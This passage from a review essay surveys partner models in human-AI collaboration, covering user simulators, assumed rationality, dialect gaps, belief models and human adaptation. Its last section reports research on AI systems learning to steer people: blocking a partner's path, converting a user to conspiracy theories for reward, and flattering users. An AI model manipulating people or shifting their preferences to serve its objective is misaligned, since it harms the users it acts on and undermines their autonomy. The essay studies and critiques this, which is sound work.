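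Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *RealUserSim* (2026) reports the same tendency to exaggerate behavioural instructions. It proposes basing the instructions on real people instead, using 7,275 behaviour profiles extracted from WildChat conversations.

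### Why fine-tuned simulators did well in one study and badly in the other

Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour, which scored only between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on the user turns in WildChat and scored 62.0, well below many ordinary role-playing models. Suh and colleagues used the same training method for their simulator, so this score seems to contradict the finding that such a simulator trains a better assistant.

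Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulated users resembled people, while Suh and colleagues measured the quality of the resulting assistant. Closer resemblance does not guarantee a better assistant, just as a model that predicted people well in Overcooked and Hanabi could be a useless practice partner. Even within the User-Sim Index, the agent's success rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only 60.3 overall, matched the human ones more closely than its success rates with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest overall score.

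But the choice of measure explains only part of the conflict, because Suh and colleagues measured resemblance to real users too. On WildChat-style conversations, their fine-tuned simulator was closer than the role-players to real users in message length, typing errors, meaning and when it ended the conversation, though not in every respect. A fine-tuned simulator was therefore more human-like in one study and less so in the other, which suggests that the difference in tasks also contributed to the conflict.

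In an open-ended chat, the simulator only has to follow a short summary of what the user wants, whereas in τ-bench it has to follow a detailed script with names, order numbers and conditions. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. UserLM-8B sometimes lost track of its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Suh and colleagues' simulator could hardly make that mistake at the start, because a real person had written its first message. The agent succeeded less often with all four fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models struggled to follow complex instructions, not because they were realistically difficult customers.

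The studies also differed in how strong the role-playing models were. In Suh and colleagues' main comparison, the role-player and the fine-tuned simulator were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. UserLM-8B was compared with much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which can follow a long script. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Suh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator worked almost as well as the 14-billion one. They did not test a role-player as capable as the best one in the UserLM-8B study.

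The results are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning a simulator on real users' messages helps when the messages come from the kind of conversation the assistant will have, but a simulator trained on casual chats imitates airline customers poorly. Neither study shows which simulator would train the best customer-service agent. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune a capable model on real customer conversations, train an agent with it, and test that agent with new customers. Zhou and colleagues did not train on the conversations they collected, because they needed them for the comparison.

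### Expecting people to be rational

A model playing a user also makes assumptions about people that are not in its prompt. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared a large set of real human decisions with the choices predicted by language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. The models' predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did.

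Suppose someone can take \$50 for certain or a 60% chance of \$100. The gamble is worth \$60 on average, so the theory predicts that everyone will take it, but many people would prefer the certain \$50. A simulator with this assumption would produce users who are too consistent and too willing to take good gambles. An assistant with the same assumption would misread a cautious user's choices, much as the robot did when it assumed too high a $\beta$.

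Liu and colleagues found that people make a similar mistake about each other. When people and models drew conclusions from somebody else's decisions, their conclusions were highly correlated. The models had apparently learned how people expect others to behave rather than how they actually behave. A model's interpretation of a user can therefore seem sensible to an observer, or to another language model acting as judge, and still be wrong.

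These models are now several generations old, and the newer studies mostly test how models themselves choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, the answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced, while in tasks about beliefs, large advanced models often answered rationally. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people and more like one another, which fits the uniform, obliging customers on τ-bench. Neither study repeats the comparison between what models predict and what people do, so they don't settle whether current models still overestimate human rationality.

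Zhou and colleagues' scores suggest that newer models do not always behave more like users. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo (73.5 versus 62.1), but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash (61.7 versus 74.7).

### Whose behaviour the simulator reproduces

Human data also come from limited groups of people. Suh and colleagues' simulator was trained only on English conversations with two older OpenAI models, held between April 2023 and May 2024. Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. A simulator that matched them perfectly might still be a poor model of customers in other countries.

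Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four shopping tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent, and also played the customer in the simulated version. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with the simulated customer, and measured the simulator's error as

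$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ the share of human attempts at that level.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
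| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

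The agent's lower success rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English is a fault in its service that simulated customers can hide. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks from each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. That is almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on the simulated figure would not know that its agent was failing the second group more often.

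Part of the measured error comes from how the study sorted tasks. It put a task in the 0% group if the agent failed all five simulated attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. This probably explains some of the difference at the hardest level, where the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. It does not explain why the simulator fitted one group of participants better than another, since all participants drew tasks from the same set.

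The choice of simulator also affected the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator could credit the agent with gains that came from a more helpful simulated customer.

Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages would not remove these gaps by itself. Suppose one user in twenty writes in a particular dialect, and the simulator reproduces that proportion. A change to the assistant that gains 1 point with everyone else and loses 10 with this group still raises the average reward by $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$ points, so training will reinforce it. Developers can give the smaller group more weight or report its results separately, but they first need enough of its conversations to simulate it well.

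## People who adapt to the AI and form beliefs about it

Most of the partner models so far, including clones and invented partners, treat the person's behaviour as fixed. Real people react to the AI, as the Overcooked players did when they learned to keep clear of self-play agents.

### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other on the same side of a narrow corridor. At every step, each can stay on her side or switch. If each assumes the other will stay, the best response for both is to switch. They then face each other again on the other side, and the same reasoning makes them switch back.

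If one of them realises that the other is reacting to her, she can stay put while the other switches sides, and they get past each other. If both wait for the other to step aside, they are stuck again.

Suppose one of the two is a robot, and the person switches with probability $a$ at each step. If the robot stays put, they pass with probability $a$, and if it switches, they pass with probability $1-a$. The robot should therefore stay put when $a$ is above 1/2. At $a = 0.9$, they would then pass in 1.1 steps on average. If the robot also switched 90% of the time, they would pass only when exactly one of them moved. The probability of that is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ per step, so they would need 5.6 steps on average.

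But $a$ can depend on the robot. Someone who has seen it stay put before may step aside sooner, or may get annoyed and refuse.

### Three levels of partner model

A partner model can include more or less of this reaction.

| The person's action depends on | Her policy | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The situation and her goal | $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ | She steps aside 90% of the time, whatever the robot has done |
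| Also what the AI did recently, $h$ | $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta, h)$ | She steps aside after the robot has stayed put twice |
| Also what she believes the AI intends, $B$ | $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta, B)$ | She steps aside once she thinks the robot is heading for a door on its side |

A person forms her beliefs about the AI largely by watching it, so the last two levels overlap. But a model based only on the AI's past actions needs examples of how people react to each kind of action, while a model of her beliefs can also predict her reaction to a new action by inferring what she would conclude from it.

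*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes robots that use the second level. Its model assumes that people remember only the last few steps. When the robot's plan differs from the person's, the person switches to the robot's plan with a certain probability, called their *adaptability*. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table together, who must agree whether to turn it clockwise or anticlockwise.

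The robot has to infer how adaptable a new partner is from how she behaves. In one experiment, people used a joystick to guide a robotic arm towards one of two bottles, while the robot rated the other bottle higher. The arm first moved straight ahead, between the two. If the person changed direction to follow it, the robot led her to the bottle it rated higher. If she kept pushing towards her own, the robot went there instead. Teams with this robot performed better than teams with a robot that always followed the person, and people trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went to the bottle it rated higher scored best by definition, because the score measured how well the robot reached that bottle, but people trusted it less.

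### What the person thinks the AI is trying to do

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built an AI on the third level. In their opening example, a person and an AI need a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and each can fetch one. The person is closer to the hydrant than to the extinguisher. An AI that expects her to take the nearest tool makes a long trip to the extinguisher. If she watches the AI and adjusts, it can save time by heading for the hydrant and leaving her the extinguisher.

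Their belief model comes from *level-k reasoning*, a theory in economics. A level-0 player pursues a goal without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player assumes that the other player is at level 0 and works out their goal. Yu and colleagues used a clone of human players as the level-0 player, so a person at level 1 expects the AI to move as people do. After seeing the AI take actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$, she gives each possible goal $g$ the probability

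$$B(g) \propto \lambda(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g),$$

where $\lambda(g)$ is her initial belief and $\hat\pi$ the clone. This is the same update that an AI makes in an assistance game, but here the person makes it about the AI. If each of the AI's first two steps is twice as likely when it wants a star as when it wants a triangle, she ends up 80% sure that it wants the star.

In the main game, a person and an AI move around an 8-by-8 grid. Each can reach a star or a triangle of their own, and they earn points only if both reach the same shape without bumping into each other. They cannot talk. Yu and colleagues recruited participants online for three experiments.

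In the first, 190 people each played 30 games and knew which shape to go for. A clone trained on most of these players predicted 79% of the other players' actions, while a model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 45%.

In the second experiment, 300 people watched four to eight moves and guessed which of two goals the player was heading for. When the moves came from an AI that wasn't trained to make its goal clear, people were right only 55% to 60% of the time, barely above chance. Yu and colleagues also trained AIs with a bonus for moves that would lead the belief model to infer the right goal. People understood these AIs much better, especially when the belief model used the clone rather than a perfect player.

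The third experiment compared five AIs. Before testing them with people, the researchers paired them with simulated partners. The table shows the average reward per game.

| Simulated partner | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Entropy pool | AI trained with a clone | AI trained with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clone | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
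| Clone that infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The AI trained with the belief model scores 0.11 higher than the AI trained with a clone if its partner infers its goal, and 0.06 lower if the partner pays no attention. It is therefore the better choice if more than about a third of partners infer its goal.

Enough real people apparently adapt to the AI and form beliefs about it for modelling those beliefs to help. Among 400 participants, who each played 30 games with one of the AIs, those paired with the belief-model AI did significantly better than those paired with any of the other four AIs. The AI trained with a clone did better than self-play, but not significantly better than Fictitious Co-Play. In a second, smaller game with 300 people, the belief-model AI again did better than self-play and the clone-trained AI.

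The belief model is less accurate than these results might suggest. When 200 people guessed another player's goal in the smaller game, the model agreed with 58% of their guesses. Assuming that everyone guessed correctly would have matched 59%. The AI's advantage may come less from predicting beliefs precisely than from making its own goal obvious. Training with a partner who watches it rewards an AI for moving in ways that are easy to read. In one layout, the AI trained this way moved up towards its star at the start, and 10 of 12 people went to their own star. The self-play AI moved down, which revealed little, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same shape as it did. In another layout, where most of the AIs waited for the person to move first, these two AIs did equally well.

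People's behaviour can also depend on what kind of partner they think they have. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When players could exchange messages every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was to copy the partner's last move, which 40% of people did. Nobody did this with an AI partner, where the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. 40% of people did so with an AI, compared with 15% with a human. The AI may also have played differently from a human, so beliefs about the partner are not the only possible cause. Either way, recordings of people playing with each other would have been a poor guide to how they play with this AI.

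### Learning who should go first

People who meet in a corridor or at a junction usually get past each other without working out each other's beliefs, because they share expectations about who gives way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tried to extract such expectations from data. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car whose path crosses the pedestrian's. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for every change of speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A crash resets both scores to zero, then deducts 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. A game lasts about six seconds.

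The researchers collected 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the games that went well with those that went badly. Three features separated them:

- **The outcome became clear early.** A neural network estimated the probabilities that the pedestrian would cross first, that the car would, or that they would crash. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 1.58 bits if all three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. It fell quickly in the best games and stayed high until late in crashes.
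- **One player claimed priority and the other yielded.** The researchers described each player's behaviour as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good games the two angles added up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both are racing, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **The player with the advantage usually went first.** This was the one who started closer or faster. The car also had a general advantage because its driver lost less in a crash.

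Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They did the same with three other sets of instructions, and 24 new people played 18 games with each of the four networks. The table scales the scores so that the score with the norms is 100.

| Who played | Both players' total | The AI's own score |
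|---|---|---|
| AI with the norms | 100 | 100 |
| AI told to put avoiding crashes first | 89 | 90 |
| AI told to infer the other player's intention first | 66 | 92 |
| AI with only a description of the game | Just over 25 | About 40 |
| Two people | 70 | 81 (average player) |

The norms raised the total nearly fourfold over the plain description, to 43% above that of two people. The plain description produced a very poor player, which makes the fourfold gain less impressive, and a simple instruction to avoid crashes achieved most of the same improvement. Crashes also strongly affect these averages. A crash gives the pair −250 points and the best possible game gives 150, so one fewer crash in every 20 games can raise the average total by up to 20 points.

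The AI that inferred the other player's intention earned nearly as much for itself as the AI with the norms, but the pair's total was a third lower. People averaged 68 points with the AI that had the norms and, judging by the percentages, at most about 45 with the one that inferred intentions. An AI can therefore use predictions of what its partner will do to take priority as easily as to cooperate.

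Yang and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot pick up these norms by imitation, but their evidence is narrower. The agents they trained on human games did worse than the AI with the norms, but only in games between AIs, and those agents all used small networks. The participants also didn't know they were playing with an AI, so the study cannot show whether people would give way to a car they knew was driverless.

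The same study shows why the corridor problem needs a tie-breaker. When each AI played with a copy of itself, the AIs without the rule about advantages scored lower. Identical players following identical rules tend to do the same thing unless the rules refer to a difference between them.

### People learn too

People also get better at working with an AI, but most experiments give them little chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies in which people worked with AI output on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. An earlier analysis of these studies had found that a person with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. But the typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether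 an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

The table shows how much better or worse the combination did than the better of the two alone, measured in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations from the AI | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

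Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right, and so learn when to rely on it.

This pattern is promising, but it is weak evidence that feedback is the cause. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of 370 results, and its interval includes zero. The tasks also mostly involved taking advice, which is simpler than coordinating movements in a kitchen. A partner model built from people's first half hour with an AI describes beginners, so designers still have reason to be careful about where their data come from.

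Few studies follow people for longer periods. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found that the people and the AI both adapted in only seven of the works it covered. In *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 teams of students (48 people) worked with the same AI teammate in weekly sessions. In some teams, the AI challenged ideas that the group had accepted too quickly, and in the others it encouraged quiet members to contribute. The analysis covers four sessions.

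Students' reactions to the AI changed at different speeds. They seemed to match their language to the AI's role from the first session, though that result was only marginally significant ($p = .095$). They rated the AI as more helpful in weeks when it contributed more, and their earlier trust in AI did not predict these ratings. Ratings of how well the team worked together changed slowly. Teams with the encouraging AI rated their teamwork lower than other teams did at the start and higher by the end ($p = .015$), even though they found their AI less helpful in every session.

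The challenging AI would have looked better if the study had stopped after one week. But it is unclear whether the encouraging AI caused the later improvement. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader", and the teams that found it least helpful improved the most, so Nixon and colleagues think the teams may have grown closer by coping with it. The researchers measured students' opinions of the collaboration, not how well the teams solved the problems.

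In another study, *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people first rated an AI teammate as less helpful than humans in the same role, but their ratings improved over repeated sessions. People's opinions don't all change in the same way, so an AI that works with someone for weeks would have to keep updating its model of that person.

### A partner model can also be used to steer

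An AI that can predict how people react can choose actions that produce the reaction that best serves its objective. If people step aside for the corridor robot 90% of the time, its best plan is to never give way, and everyone in the building would end up walking around it. A shared reward would not discourage this if it counts only how quickly the two get past each other, because the reward is the same whoever moves.

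Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an AI can learn how to steer people from ordinary recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. Their method, offline reinforcement learning, learns from existing data without any practice. None of the recorded games contained a successful attempt at the kind of influence the AI later used.

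In one task, a soup was worth double if the human delivered it. The AI learned to put a plate on the counter next to the person and walk away, and in one game the person dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup. The AI had combined two behaviors from the recordings, in which some players left plates on counters and some picked up nearby plates.

In another task, soups made only from tomatoes were worth double. A second version of the AI estimated the person's current strategy from their recent moves. It blocked the person when they headed for the onions and went back to its own work once they turned to the tomatoes.

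With ten people as partners, these agents scored higher than clones of human players and, in the first set of tasks, also higher than Fictitious Co-Play. Hong and colleagues note that rewards were much higher in the last 100 timesteps of a round than in the first 100. This is weak evidence that the agents influenced people, since every round starts with empty pots. A better test used a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. In the tomato task, all the agents scored about the same with this partner, so the advantage with people came mainly from changing what the people did.

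In these games, the AI's influence raised the players' shared score. Hong and colleagues call this influence a "double-edged sword", because an AI with the wrong objective could use the same skill to make people do worse. They propose making the AI uncertain about its objective.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that leaving people's reactions out of the model does not remove the problem. A reinforcement-learning system can still learn to change people if doing so increases its reward, even if its designers assumed that people's preferences never change.

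They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if an AI kept showing them to him. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. An AI that maximizes the total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Judging every step by his original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob already believed the theories, the AI would then keep showing them to him. More generally, this rule would hold people to views they might have outgrown.

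This suggests one test for acceptable influence: whether the person would approve of it by her preferences both before and after. Steering a cook towards tomatoes probably passes, since she wanted points all along and just didn't know about the bonus. Converting Bob fails. However, the test doesn't cover the method of influence. A cook might be glad to learn about the tomatoes and still resent the AI for blocking her path when it could have told her.

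The test, applied strictly, also rules out a lot of useful help. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Having the AI plan less far ahead can remove its incentive to change someone for a later reward, as with Bob, but it can also encourage other kinds of influence.

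An AI can shift users' preferences without planning to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,400 American adults. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks, and it either flattered them, challenged them or stayed neutral. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying, though a user might rate every one of those conversations highly.

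Designers can also limit how an AI influences people. The AI that moved early towards its star influenced people by showing them its goal, but they could still choose the triangle, whereas the AI that blocked the onions took an option away. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robotic arm had another safeguard: it gave way to anyone who kept pushing the other way. This protects only people who resist, and the arm can't distinguish someone who agrees from someone who follows it because she is tired of fighting the joystick.
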